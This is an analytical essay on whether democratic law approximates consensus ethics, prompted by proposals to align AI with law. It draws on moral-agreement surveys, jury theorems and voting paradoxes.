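# Democratic Law as an Approximation of Consensus Ethics

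## The claim that democratic law is equivalent to consensus ethics

Democratic law is the set of rules made by elected legislatures, or bodies that answer to them, under procedures the community accepts. Consensus ethics is the set of moral judgments that a large majority of a community shares. Most people would expect the two to overlap a good deal, since murder, theft and fraud are both illegal and immoral. Some writers on AI safety make the stronger claim that the overlap is close enough for the law to serve in place of the ethics.

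Interest in this claim comes from AI alignment, the problem of deciding how AI systems should act and getting them to do so. Deciding how they should act seems to require a statement of what people value, and nobody has one that everyone accepts. Legislatures, however, regularly publish rules. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) presents law as a body of knowledge and practice that could support more legitimate and effective approaches to alignment. One could accept this and still doubt that law and shared morality have the same content, which is primarily a claim about human societies rather than machines.

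### Johnston's thesis

The independent researcher Jeffrey Johnston makes the claim most plainly in *A Case for AI Safety via Law* (2023), where he writes that democratically developed law is "essentially equivalent" to consensus ethics. He argues that both are human inventions for the wellbeing of individuals and the collective, and that both express shared values that a culture settles through "rational consideration and negotiation". He distinguishes these from the values of particular individuals, which he thinks often rest on emotion, irrational ideology or confusion. In the comments on the paper's LessWrong version, he shortened this to "Law = Ethics". He had taken a similar position in 2010, when he commented on LessWrong as JWJohnston that "Law = Codified Ethics".

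Johnston pictures a legal system as a core of moral values, the spirit of the law, inside a much larger shell of detailed rules, the letter of the law. For tax law, the core would include the purpose of taxes and the reasons people should pay their fair share, and the shell would contain the tax code. When a rule conflicts with the core, he wants interpreters to favor the core, and he expects this to expose loopholes.

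This is partly description and partly a proposal for reform. Johnston finds cores in existing documents (the preamble to the US Constitution names justice, domestic tranquility, the general welfare and liberty), but he also recommends that legal systems mark out their core values more clearly. If the equivalence holds mainly in the core, it is weak. Nearly everyone can endorse justice and liberty, partly because those words leave open whether a doctor may help a patient to die. Judges and officials have to decide at the level of the shell, so the equivalence would have to hold there to be of much use.

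Johnston's definition of law is also broader than his thesis, which is about democratically developed law. He defines law as any codified, sufficiently binding rule that prohibits or prescribes conduct for particular agents in a particular setting. His examples include constitutions, statutes, decrees, executive orders, treaties, leases, software license agreements, the laws of chess, and the rules of homeowner associations, classrooms and households. Few of these come from anything like a democratic process. A software company, for example, drafts its license and the customer clicks to accept it. His historical evidence that law rests on ethical values includes the codes of Ur-Nammu and Hammurabi, which were the work of kings, though he says himself that the commandments of kings are not democratic law.

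Johnston could reply that a contract has the agreement of everyone who signs it, not just a majority, but an agreement between two parties is not the moral judgment of a community and can conflict with it. In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a book on the legal enforcement of morality, the philosopher Steven Wall (2023) gives the example of a court that refuses to uphold a freely made contract because its terms are grossly unfair. So the equivalence can only apply to the democratic part of what Johnston calls law, which excludes much of what he would have AI systems obey.

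### Positive and critical morality

"Ethics" is as ambiguous here as "law". The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished positive morality, the moral opinions a group actually holds, from critical morality, the standards by which anyone can judge whether those opinions are defensible. Wall calls what a group actually accepts "social morality" and treats it as a subject for sociologists and anthropologists. Principles of critical morality have to be defended by argument, and they may be sound even if no society has ever adopted them.

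Consensus ethics is the part of positive morality that a large majority shares, and wide agreement does not guarantee that it is good. Wall uses the example of a society whose accepted morality sustains chattel slavery to argue that societies have no unqualified right to enforce their own moral codes. The example also matters for the equivalence claim, because a legislature in such a society could follow the consensus perfectly and produce laws that uphold slavery. Johnston has a partial answer, since he wants law to reflect the agreement of a "significant majority of those affected", and slavery affects the enslaved most. This helps only where the enslaved are numerous enough to prevent everyone else from forming a significant majority.

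Some people knowingly accept this consequence. The British judge Patrick Devlin, Hart's opponent in the 1960s, held that a lawmaker has to ascertain "not the true belief but the common belief" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Limits of Law*). Devlin thought that common beliefs could be wrong, but on Wall's reading he also thought that a lawmaker in a democracy has a duty to defer to the people he serves.

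It is hard to tell whether JWJohnston agrees with Devlin. He seems to in the 2010 comments, where he imagined a future consensus in favor of forced sterilization, to prevent greater harms, and wrote that a system of law like his should be able to handle it. That position accepts positive morality whatever it supports. In 2023, however, he said that legal processes yield values that are "wise" and "aspirational", and he recommended social action to reaffirm the beneficial values in the core when bad actors or false information sway the public. "Wise" and "beneficial" are judgments of critical morality, and counting supporters cannot establish them. A rule's legal status cannot establish them either, at least for legal positivists, who hold that the merits of a law do not determine whether it exists, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Positivism* explains.

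The version worth testing is the one about positive morality. It is the more modest of the two, and evidence can bear on it.

### The argument in steps

Johnston spreads his reasons over several headings. In order, they come to four premises and a conclusion:

1. A moral consensus exists. On enough questions, a large majority of the community shares a judgment.
2. Lawmaking registers it. Democratic procedures turn those shared judgments into rules.
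3. Negotiation refines it. Deliberation filters out passing emotion, ideology and confusion, and what remains is the accumulated "wisdom of crowds".
4. Amendment keeps it current. When values or circumstances change, legislatures change the rules.
5. So law can stand in for the consensus. Anyone who wants to know what the community's ethics require can consult the law.

Each premise needs evidence of its own, but some trouble is visible before any evidence comes in.

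Johnston writes that democratic law, "to be effective", should reflect the agreement of a significant majority. With "should", Johnston sets a standard without saying that actual statutes meet it. If a statute that most people oppose merely counts as ineffective, then no statute could count against the thesis. The thesis would be true by definition and useless as a guide to the laws that legislatures have passed.

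The second premise also depends on lawmakers being hard to capture. Johnston asserts that a minority of people and AIs, "however powerful", cannot game laws for selfish ends. He offers no argument for this, and earlier in the paper he says people justifiably criticize legal systems for being open to gaming, among other faults. Johnston repeated the surrounding passage almost word for word in his December 2023 summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, but left out the sentence about a minority being unable to game laws.

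The third premise is in tension with the second, because a procedure can't refine opinion without changing the opinion it is supposed to register. Suppose that most voters want a harsh penalty, but hearings and committee work persuade the legislature to adopt a mild one. The result may well be better law, but it is further from what the majority thinks. Johnston could say that the target is what people would think after the same hearings. That is a respectable position, but an opinion poll would no longer measure the target, and someone would have to explain how to measure it instead.

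One of the advantages Johnston lists is in tension with the fourth premise. He praises legal systems for responding to changes in moral values, and under the next heading he praises them for restraining overly rapid change. A system can do some of both, but every restraint on change delays it, and during the delay the law reflects an outdated consensus.

### Four strengths of the conclusion

"Stand in for" can mean at least four things, and they need very different amounts of support.

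- Law is identical with the consensus. This is "Law = Ethics" at face value, and a single act on which the two disagree refutes it.
- Law approximates the consensus. The two differ, but by little, and in a way that people can allow for.
- Law is evidence of the consensus. Learning that an act is illegal makes it more likely that the community condemns it. This can be true even when the fit is poor.
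- Law is the most legitimate substitute for the consensus. Here the content of the two need not match at all. What matters is that lawmakers had the right to decide.

Johnston cannot consistently hold that democratic law and consensus ethics are identical, since he sets out remedies for cases where "laws conflict with public opinion". Devlin wanted lawmakers to follow the common morality, but he did not think law and morality were identical either. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, he pointed out that the crime of murder differs from the moral wrong of murder, because the law must "trim the edges" to get a line sharp enough for acquittal or conviction. He also took it for granted that adultery was wrong but thought it should not be a crime.

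Treating law and ethics as identical would also create a problem for Johnston's project. A commenter on *A Case for AI Safety via Law* told him that he had to show that laws are distinct enough from human values, and that following laws would nonetheless prevent violations of those values. Johnston rejected the first requirement in the exchange that produced "Law = Ethics". The commenter answered that the proposal lost its meaning without that distinction. That seems right if the equation is read strictly, because getting a machine to understand and follow the law would then be exactly as hard as getting it to understand and follow ethics.

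The claim of legitimacy comes from the legal scholar John Nay, whom Johnston quotes with approval. In *Aligning AI Agents with Humans through Law as Information* (2025), Nay proposes aligning AI with democratically developed law because it gives legitimate grounding, though he acknowledges that law reflects the structure of political power in a society.

"Essentially equivalent" most naturally means that democratic law approximates consensus ethics. An approximation requires a definite target and a measure of distance from it. When 3.14 is used to approximate π, the target is π, and subtraction gives an error of about 0.0016. Without a target, "approximates" means nothing, and without a measure, nobody can say whether the fit is good. Users also need to know the direction of the error to correct for it. Because 3.14 is too low, anyone who uses it knows to adjust upward.

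### Ten kinds of act

A simple hypothetical example shows what these requirements mean for law. A community has views on ten kinds of act. Large majorities condemn five of them and allow three, and opinion is evenly split on the other two. The legislature has forbidden four of the five condemned acts, one of the three allowed acts and one of the two disputed acts.

| | Law forbids | Law permits |
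|---|---|---|
| Consensus condemns (5) | 4 | 1 |
| Consensus allows (3) | 1 | 2 |
| No consensus (2) | 1 | 1 |

Over-inclusion occurs when the law forbids or requires something that the moral consensus does not, such as when it bans an act that most people think is fine. Under-inclusion occurs when the consensus forbids or requires something that the law does not, such as when the law permits an act that most people condemn.

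When a legislature bans a disputed act, it settles a dispute. No consensus forbids or allows the act, so the ban is neither over-inclusion nor under-inclusion. Settling the dispute may be very useful, and it may be what legislatures are chiefly for, but the resulting rule doesn't approximate consensus ethics because there is no consensus to approximate. The same is true when a disputed act remains legal, where the law has in effect sided with the people who would allow it.

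The law matches the consensus on six of the eight acts where one exists, or 75 percent. If both disputed acts count as failures, the score is six out of ten. If they count as successes, on the ground that a legitimate body decided them, it is eight out of ten. The score therefore varies by 20 percentage points depending on how disputed acts are counted, even though the law is the same. It would also change if acts were weighted by gravity, because a mismatch on cruelty to children is a more serious error than one on queue-jumping.

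Totals can also mislead. Of the eight acts with a consensus, the community condemns five and the law forbids five, but these totals match only because two errors cancel. The law permits one act that the community condemns and forbids one that the community does not condemn. If the legislature had erred only by being too lenient, the community would condemn every act the law forbids, and a person who followed the law would know to add scruples and never to drop any. With one error in each direction, that person cannot tell whether to be stricter or laxer than the law.

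The law does better as evidence of what the community condemns. An act picked at random from the ten has a 50 percent chance of being condemned. That chance rises to four in six, about 67 percent, if the act is illegal, and falls to one in four if it is legal. But a person who treated legality as proof of moral approval would be wrong about two of the four legal acts, because the community condemns one and is divided over the other.

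All these figures depend on where the line between consensus and dispute is drawn, and Johnston's "significant majority" does not specify a percentage. Suppose that 65 percent of the community condemns the disputed act that the law forbids. If consensus requires 60 percent, the ban matches the consensus, and the law agrees with the consensus on seven acts out of nine. If it requires 70 percent, the act remains disputed and the ban has no consensus to match.

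## What a moral consensus is and how much of one exists

Johnston's first premise is that, on enough questions, a large majority of the community shares a moral judgment. People mean at least four different things by "consensus", and a law can match one of them but not the others, so a survey alone can't settle whether the premise is true.

### Four meanings of consensus

The simplest meaning of moral consensus is majority opinion as measured by polls. To match it, the law would have to agree, issue by issue, with what most people tell an interviewer. Anyone can check whether it does, but the result depends on how the pollster designs the poll. Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, argue that such choices are themselves moral ones: who gets a say, how to elicit their judgments, and above all which rule to use for combining them. They are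 writing about machines that follow collective opinion, but the point holds for legislatures too. Suppose that 40 percent of a country call an act wrong, 35 percent call it acceptable, and 25 percent say it isn't a moral issue. No answer has a majority, but if the pollster merges the last two, a 60 percent majority does not call the act wrong.

Consensus can also mean agreement on a short list of basic wrongs, such as killing, assault, theft and fraud. To match this consensus, the law only has to forbid these wrongs. Almost every legal system does so, including undemocratic ones such as Hammurabi's, which punished theft. Democratic law therefore matches the consensus, but democratic procedure doesn't explain the match, and the match gives no reason to prefer democratic law to the commands of kings.

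The philosopher John Rawls described a more demanding kind of agreement in *Political Liberalism* (1993). He assumed that free people will keep disagreeing about religion and how to live. In what he called an overlapping consensus, they still endorse the same political principles, each for reasons from their own doctrine. A Christian might support religious toleration because forced faith is worthless to God, and a utilitarian because persecution makes people miserable. Rawls distinguished this from a truce, which each side keeps only until it is strong enough to win. People in an overlapping consensus would keep to the principles even if their own side came to power.

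Rawls's overlapping consensus covers constitutional essentials and basic justice. He thought many, if not most, political questions fall outside it, including much tax legislation, pollution control and funding for museums. A constitution and a bill of rights could therefore match an overlapping consensus, but a tax code could at most be compatible with one, because the agreed principles don't determine tax rates.

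The last meaning is agreement under ideal conditions. Under the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas's discourse principle, a norm is valid only if everyone it might affect could agree to it in a rational discussion, roughly one where all can speak and only reasons carry weight. In 2004 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a similar idea called coherent extrapolated volition. In the definition that Johnston quotes, it is "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", had grown up farther together, and were more like the people we wish we were. It counts only where these improved wishes converge. To match an ideal of this kind, the law would have to contain what people would accept under those conditions, regardless of what they accept now.

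### Whether law delivers extrapolated volition

Johnston says that his law-based approach meets the requirements of Yudkowsky's proposal. In his view, legal processes track changing human wishes and therefore yield values that are convergent, coherent and suitably extrapolated.

But tracking people's wishes is different from extrapolating them. A legislature that follows opinion perfectly gives people what they want at the time. Extrapolating their wishes means working out what they would want if they were better informed and had thought for longer. The two give the same result only if public opinion reliably moves toward the better-informed view, and Johnston gives no argument that it does.

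The claim about convergence has a similar problem. Legislatures vote because their members disagree, and a bill that passes by 51 votes to 49 binds everyone. Coherent extrapolated volition would provide no guidance on such a question unless better information resolved the disagreement. On coherence, Johnston himself lists inconsistency among the faults that people justifiably criticize in legal systems.

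Johnston's claim is easier to defend in a more modest form, that lawmaking is a crude attempt at extrapolation and might become a better one. Legislators learn from hearings, a second chamber makes them think for longer, and appeal courts remove some contradictions. Johnston also says that laws should rest on careful analysis and effective simulation, and he expects AI assistants to help people look after their interests in the legal process. The modest version seems fair, but nobody can observe what people would want under ideal conditions, so nobody can say how close lawmaking has come to it.

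Johnston's two claims are also hard to reconcile. If democratic law is equivalent to the judgments people now share, and also produces the judgments they would share if they knew more, then the public has nothing left to learn about ethics. He plainly doesn't believe that, since he worries that false information and irrational thinking mislead the public. He has to choose between the actual consensus and the ideal one, and only the actual one can be measured.

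### Agreement without shared reasons

In a 1995 article, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described "incompletely theorized agreements", in which people accept an outcome without agreeing on why it is right. Two people may both want to protect an endangered species, one because it might yield a medicine and the other because humans have no right to wipe it out. Sunstein thought such agreements allow judges and citizens who differ deeply to settle cases and live together. He was mostly interested in agreement on particular results, but people can also agree on an abstraction and disagree about how to apply it. Johnston finds this second kind of agreement in the words "justice" and "liberty".

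If consensus ethics is the set of moral judgments that a large majority shares, then a shared verdict belongs to it, whatever the reasons. But people who agree on one case for different reasons may disagree on the next. Imagine that 80 percent of a country supports its legal ban on all kidney sales. Half of these supporters think buyers exploit the poor, and the other half think nobody should sell parts of the body. Someone then proposes a scheme with high fixed prices, lifelong medical care for sellers and a rule that only the well-off may sell. The first half may well drop their objection, leaving 40 percent of the country opposed. The law would still forbid these sales, but no consensus would support applying it to them.

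People can also accept an outcome for reasons that aren't moral. A legislator who votes for the kidney ban in return for a new bridge in her district has agreed to the ban without expressing a moral judgment about it. Broad support for a law is therefore weaker evidence of shared ethics than it looks.

### How people rank crimes

The best-known evidence of broad moral agreement comes from Robinson and Kurzban's 2007 paper *Concordance and Conflict in Intuitions of Justice*, which reported that people widely share specific and nuanced intuitions about physical aggression, taking without consent and deception in transactions. Participants read 24 short descriptions of crimes and ranked them by how much punishment the offender deserved. The crimes ranged from mild ones, such as taking two pies home from an all-you-can-eat buffet, to severe ones, such as kidnapping, raping, torturing and strangling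 a child.

The study measured agreement with a statistic called Kendall's W, which is 1 when everyone gives the same ranking and 0 when the rankings show no agreement. To calculate it, one adds up the ranks that each item received and checks how far these totals spread out. If *m* people rank *n* items without ties, and S is the sum of the squared differences between the totals and their average, then

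W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n)).

Suppose three people rank three crimes. If they all agree, the totals are 3, 6 and 9, so S is 18 and W is 1. If one of them reverses the order, the totals are 5, 6 and 7, so S drops to 2 and W to about 0.11. In a large sample, W is almost the same as the average rank correlation between pairs of participants.

*The Origins of Shared Intuitions of Justice* (Jones, Robinson and Kurzban, 2007) reports a W of 0.95 for the 24 crimes, as high as one might expect if people were comparing the brightness of groups of spots. W is typically 0.52 when readers of travel magazines rank eight destinations, and it was 0.095 when economists ranked the top 20 journals in their field. *Putting Desert in Its Place* (Slobogin and Brinkley-Rubinstein, 2013) gives the original result for the crimes as 0.88 instead of 0.95, which is still very high, and reports 0.836 for 12 of the same scenarios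 with a new online sample.

This is good evidence against the view, common among criminal law scholars at the time, that people's ideas of deserved punishment are too vague and varied to agree. It is much weaker evidence about how far agreement extends. *Realism, Punishment, and Reform* (Robinson, Jones and Kurzban, 2010) explains that the researchers built the 24 scenarios only from principles they knew to be nearly unanimous, such as that injuring a person is worse than damaging property and that causing harm on purpose is worse than causing it recklessly. The study shows that people who share these principles also apply them alike to particular cases, but it could not measure what proportion of moral questions such principles settle.

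The range of the scenarios also helps keep W high. Nearly everyone will rank the pies below the murdered child, and W gives a lot of weight to differences that large. People can still disagree about close cases. When Slobogin and Brinkley-Rubinstein asked participants which of two neighboring crimes deserved more punishment, between 20 and 25 percent took the minority side in four of the six pairs.

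### Where the agreement stops

Robinson and Kurzban ran a second study to find where agreement breaks down. According to Robinson and colleagues, it broke down for drunk driving, drug offenses, date rape, prostitution, alcohol use, abortion and bestiality. They describe a continuum from a small core of near unanimity to wide disagreement. They define the core as whatever people strongly agree on across demographic groups, which is reasonable but makes "people agree about the core" true by definition. The informative finding is that the core includes cases of violence and theft but none from many other types of offense.

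Even theft belongs to the core only when the details are uncontroversial. In one scenario, John steals a clock radio from a car. Robinson and colleagues concede that people would agree less about how bad the theft was if he had stolen the ashes of the owner's father, because they differ on what the ashes are worth.

Critics raised this sort of case. Braman, Kahan and Hoffman (2009) opened *Some Realism About Punishment Naturalism* with someone who can get to a best friend's wedding in time only by stealing a rich passenger's bus ticket. They argued that a wide range of studies contradicts the idea that people broadly share highly nuanced intuitions about most forms of crime. Robinson and colleagues replied that they had never claimed agreement about most crimes, about what should be criminal, or about what justifies an otherwise criminal act. In their rejoinder, *A Core of Agreement*, Braman,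 Kahan and Hoffman (2010) took this as common ground and welcomed the acknowledgment that people also disagree about whether some conduct should be a crime at all. They maintained that evaluations of wrongdoing vary significantly across cultural groups.

Both sides of the debate accept that people can agree theft is wrong and still disagree about when taking something is excusable. For the equivalence claim, this shared view matters more than who won. A legislature has to write those excuses into the statute or leave them to a judge.

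The law also has to set punishments, and agreement on how to rank crimes does not carry over to how severely to punish them. W ignores the size of punishments. If one person would give a thief a month, a robber a year and a murderer ten years, and another would give them a year, ten years and death, their rankings agree perfectly. Slobogin and Brinkley-Rubinstein asked participants to choose from 30 options, from no liability to the death penalty. For the death of a baby left in a car, the range that should hold about 95 percent of the answers ran from two weeks to death. For most of the crimes, no more than a quarter of participants chose the same sentence.

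Robinson replies in *Judgments about Justice as a Human Universal* that there are few meaningfully different punishments and a great many distinguishable cases, so a full ranking assigns each case a specific sentence. This requires a community to fix its maximum punishment first. Slobogin and Brinkley-Rubinstein object that people disagree about the maximum, as the debates about capital punishment and life without parole show, and that the public is more likely to notice a sentence than its place in a ranking. Their objection seems right as applied to Johnston's premise, because a legislature can't work out whether robbers should serve two years or twelve from a consensus that robbery is worse than theft.

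The same experiment suggests that some of the agreement on ranking is incompletely theorized in Sunstein's sense. About half of the 530 participants read the original scenarios, and the rest read versions that added a fact to one crime in each pair. Among those who read the originals, 94 percent thought that stealing a T-shirt deserved more punishment than taking the pies. Among those who read that the T-shirt thief had apologized and paid the owner, 59 percent thought so. In another pair, 80 percent of those who read the original thought a robbery and beating was worse than an assault at a station. When the man who committed the assault vowed to do it again, 52 percent thought the assault was worse. One explanation is that people who agreed on the original order differed over how much remorse and future danger should matter, which the original scenarios didn't mention. The added facts changed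 opinion much less in the pairs that involved killings.

W fell only from 0.836 to 0.816 when the researchers added these facts, so an overall score can evidently stay high while the majorities on particular questions disappear.

### Moral judgments in 25 countries

Ranking crimes is an unusual task, and pollsters ask people more directly whether an act is wrong. In the latest large cross-national survey, the American polling organization Pew Research Center (2026) asked people in 25 countries whether each of nine behaviors was morally unacceptable, morally acceptable or not a moral issue. More than 30,000 people took part between January and May 2025, according to the news report *Americans most likely to question fellow citizens' morals* (2026).

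Extramarital affairs came closest to general condemnation. In the median country, 77 percent of adults called them morally unacceptable, and Catholic World Report's *Pew report examines how people rate fellow citizens' morals* adds that at least half did so in every country. FOX 13 Seattle's *When it comes to morality, there's one thing almost all Americans think* (2026) reports that 90 percent of Americans called affairs wrong and only 2 percent called them acceptable. Agreement was weaker in Germany, at 55 percent, and France, at 53 percent, according to Pew Research Center's *In 25-Country Survey, Americans Especially Likely To View Fellow Citizens as Morally Bad* (2026). It is hard to call either figure a "significant majority".

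In the figures Pew highlighted, countries differed most on homosexuality. The share of adults who called it morally wrong was 5 percent in Germany and Sweden, 39 percent in the United States, 93 percent in Indonesia and 96 percent in Nigeria.

| Share calling it morally wrong | Extramarital affairs | Homosexuality |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 55% | 5% |
| United States | 90% | 39% |
| Indonesia | 92% | 93% |

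These figures do limited damage to Johnston's premise. He allows different legal systems to coexist, so he needs agreement only within a community, and Indonesia and Germany each have it on homosexuality. But the figures do rule out a single consensus for law everywhere to match, because two countries can each have a nearly complete consensus and hold opposite views.

Division within a country is the more serious problem for him. Pew Research Center found that Americans are almost evenly split over abortion and pornography, so US abortion law has no consensus to match. Opinion is often more settled elsewhere. Most adults in many European countries call abortion acceptable or not a moral issue, while majorities in several Latin American and African countries call it unacceptable.

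Agreement can also decline quickly. In Kenya, 59 percent of adults called divorce morally wrong in 2013 and 30 percent did in 2025, according to Religion Unplugged's *Most Americans Think Their Fellow Citizens Are ‘Morally Bad’*. A legislature that relaxed its divorce laws in response would be following people's wishes, as Johnston recommends. But the percentages don't show whether Kenyans had come closer to what they would think under ideal conditions.

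All of these Pew numbers measure what people consider wrong, not what they think the law should forbid. Some of the 90 percent of Americans who condemn affairs would be appalled to see the police investigate one. A legislature that wanted to follow its public would need to know both judgments, because people who agree that something is wrong may disagree about whether to outlaw it.

### What is left of the first premise

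The evidence supports a narrower premise than Johnston's. Large majorities condemn serious violence and theft, and in clear cases they largely agree about which acts are worse. This agreement covers some of the most important things that law does, and it should matter a lot if acts are weighted by how serious they are.

Moral consensus covers much less of what legislatures debate. Hardly any legislator proposes to legalize robbery, but legislators do argue about how long robbers should spend in prison, what counts as consent to sex, and whether to permit abortion or drugs. The public is also divided on many of these questions. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron treats such disagreement as the normal condition of politics. Legislatures also spend much of their time on matters such as pension rules and building permits, about which many people may have no moral judgment. Neither the 24 crimes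 nor the nine behaviors are a representative sample of this work, so they cannot be used to calculate what percentage of laws have a consensus behind them.

That unknown percentage matters a great deal to the equivalence claim. In the earlier example of ten kinds of act, the two disputed kinds could move the law's score by 20 percentage points. If six were disputed, the score could move by 60 points, and whether law approximates consensus ethics would depend mostly on how one counted the disputed kinds.

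## How voting and bargaining turn moral opinions into law

Even when most people share a moral judgment, someone has to turn it into a statute. Johnston's second and third premises are that democratic lawmaking registers such judgments and that it refines them. There is a respectable mathematical case that crowds can make good judgments, but there are also proofs that an honest, accurately counted election can produce laws that most voters oppose.

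### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the French philosopher and mathematician Condorcet argued that a majority can be much more reliable than the people in it. Suppose a question has two possible answers, one of which is correct. Each of *n* voters, where *n* is odd, has the same probability *p* of choosing the correct answer, and their votes are statistically independent. The probability that the majority is correct is then

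P = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

where k runs from (n + 1)/2 to n, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of n. Each term in the sum is the probability that exactly k voters are right.

With three voters who are each right with probability p = 0.6, the majority is right with probability P = 0.648, only a little better than asking one of them. With 101 such voters, P is about 0.979. But if p is 0.4, the majority of 101 voters has only a 0.021 chance of being right, and asking one person would be better. As the number of voters n grows, P approaches 1 if p is above one half and 0 if p is below it.

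The independence assumption is hard to satisfy. A secret ballot stops voters from copying one another, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains, they will still tend to make the same mistakes if they have seen the same misleading evidence or learned to look at things the same way. Johnston says shared values are "culturally determined", and culture is a common influence of this kind. In a society that takes slavery for granted, a million voters may judge slavery no better than a hundred would.

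The same entry describes a revised theorem that allows for influences voters share. Suppose the information available to all voters is sound on 80 percent of questions, where each voter has a 60 percent chance of being right, and misleading on the other 20 percent, where the chance is 40 percent. A single voter is right 56 percent of the time, and a majority of 101 voters is right about 79 percent of the time. Adding millions more voters can't raise the figure above 80 percent, because the majority of a large group is almost certain to be wrong when the information is misleading.

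The theorem is about correctness by a standard independent of the vote, whereas the equivalence claim is about agreement with what people think. If the correct answer is whatever most people think, a referendum gets it right automatically and the theorem adds nothing, but it could add something in a legislature. If 101 legislators each have a 60 percent chance of reading public opinion correctly, and each votes for what he or she believes the public wants, the chamber will follow the public about 98 percent of the time. This is probably the best use Johnston could make of Condorcet for his second premise. But legislators would have to ignore their own convictions and their party's instructions, and they couldn't all get their impression of the public from the same lobbyists and headlines.

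For the third premise, "correct" has to mean something like "morally better". Critics of jury theorems often doubt that moral questions have correct answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that a moral fact constructed by a society would be enough, as long as the society constructed it before the vote. That reply lets the theorem apply, but it doesn't show whether voters on a given moral question are more like the 0.6 group or the 0.4 group.

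### Landemore on the diversity of voters

The political theorist Hélène Landemore relies less on numbers. In *Democratic Reason* (2013), she argues that open deliberation followed by majority vote tends to produce better decisions than rule by a few clever people, because a larger group contains more ways of seeing a problem. She cites the film *Twelve Angry Men*, in which a juror who grew up in a slum knows how people hold a switchblade and another notices the marks left by glasses on a witness's nose. Neither observation requires unusual intelligence, but twelve similar men might have missed both.

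Landemore draws on work by the economist Lu Hong and the social scientist Scott Page. One of Page's results is that the squared error of a group's average guess equals the members' average squared error minus the variance of their guesses. Suppose three legislators estimate that a lower speed limit will save 30, 60 and 90 lives a year, and the true number is 50. Their squared errors are 400, 100 and 1,600, which average 700, and the variance of their guesses is 600. The group's average guess is 60, so its squared error is 100, which is 700 minus 600. For a given level of individual error, more disagreement makes the group more accurate.

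Hong and Page also have a more ambitious theorem, which says that diverse problem-solvers can outperform the individually best ones. The mathematician Abigail Thompson argued in 2014 that this theorem has little mathematical content. Her criticism doesn't affect the identity, which is simple algebra, but the identity applies only where there is a true number to measure errors against. There is a true number of lives saved by a speed limit, but whether those lives justify the inconvenience to everyone else is a moral question, with no agreed answer to check guesses against.

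Landemore's argument is also somewhat hard to reconcile with Johnston's first premise. Her argument is strongest where people differ, because a community whose members all reasoned alike would gain little from deliberating. But consensus ethics covers only what people share. Her argument therefore mainly supports the claim that lawmaking improves on opinion where people disagree, and in those cases there is no consensus for the law to match.

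### How a party wins with unpopular positions

Most voters in a modern democracy vote for parties or candidates rather than directly on laws. Each party or candidate holds positions on many issues, and this bundling can reverse the majority's wishes. The standard example is Ostrogorski's paradox, named after the Russian political scientist Moisey Ostrogorski. Suppose that parties X and Y take opposite sides on three issues, and five voters each support the party they agree with on more issues.

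| | Issue 1 | Issue 2 | Issue 3 | Votes for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | X | Y | Y | Y |
| Voter 2 | Y | X | Y | Y |
| Voter 3 | Y | Y | X | Y |
| Voter 4 | X | X | X | X |
| Voter 5 | X | X | X | X |
| Majority | X | X | X | Y |

Party Y wins by three votes to two, but on each issue three of the five voters agree with X. If Y keeps its promises, it will pass three laws that the majority opposes. Baharav, Constantinescu and Wattenhofer (2025) use the same pattern of opinion in *Condorcet Winners and Anscombe's Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting* and call it Anscombe's paradox. It is an extreme form of Ostrogorski's paradox in which the majority's positions lose to their exact opposites.

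Johnston should take comfort that the extreme form of the paradox can't occur if the majorities on the issues average at least three-quarters. In the example they average only 60 percent. The extreme form also can't occur if every pair of voters disagrees on less than about 41 percent of the issues, according to *Computing the Best Policy That Survives a Vote* (2023). Voters 1 and 2 disagree on two issues out of three. So if "consensus" means a large majority, and an election is about matters of consensus, the winner's program can't be the reverse of what the public wants.

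This protection depends on how much voters care about each issue. Baharav and colleagues extend the three-quarters rule to voters who weigh issues differently, but the average then has to take those weights into account. Suppose five voters each agree with X on four of five issues and with Y on the fifth, which is different for each voter. X's position has 80 percent support on every issue. But if each voter cares only about the issue on which he or she agrees with Y, Y wins unanimously. Few real voters care about only one issue, but a small group that votes on a single issue can have more influence on a party than a large majority that cares little about it.

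Parties can also avoid the problem by agreeing, as they do about banning robbery. Ostrogorski's paradox mostly threatens laws on which the parties differ.

### Consistent legislators and inconsistent laws

Letting representatives vote on one issue at a time removes the bundling but creates a different problem. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, describe a party that votes in January to reduce taxes and in June to increase defense spending, and must decide in September whether to cut other spending. Suppose three legislators face these questions. All of them think the government shouldn't borrow, so they accept that a tax cut and more defense spending together require cuts elsewhere.

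| | Cut taxes? | Spend more on defense? | Cut other spending? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislator A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Legislator B | Yes | No | No |
| Legislator C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each legislator is consistent, but their majority votes have cut taxes, raised defense spending and left the rest of the budget alone, so the government must borrow, which all three oppose. List and Pettit call this a discursive dilemma. It can also arise with moral rules. One majority may think the law should forbid cruelty to animals, another that a certain farming method is cruel, and a third that the method should remain legal.

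This result requires at least three connected questions. If a rule links only two, such as "don't both cut taxes and raise defense spending", majority voting can't violate it when every voter respects it. Any two majorities of the same group share at least one member, who would have to support both measures. Three majorities, however, need not have a member in common. Grandi (2014), in *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory*, proves more generally that majority rule always respects the constraints on voters' opinions exactly when those constraints can be split into conditions that each involve no more than two questions.

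A better voting rule won't fully solve the problem. List and Pettit prove that no procedure can accept every combination of consistent individual opinions, treat all people alike, treat all propositions alike, and always produce a complete, consistent set of judgments that is closed under logical implication. *The Logical Space of Democracy* (List 2011) presents the choice as a trilemma, in which a procedure can have at most two of the three properties Johnston would like democratic law to have: tolerance for any mix of opinions, respect for majorities, and consistency.

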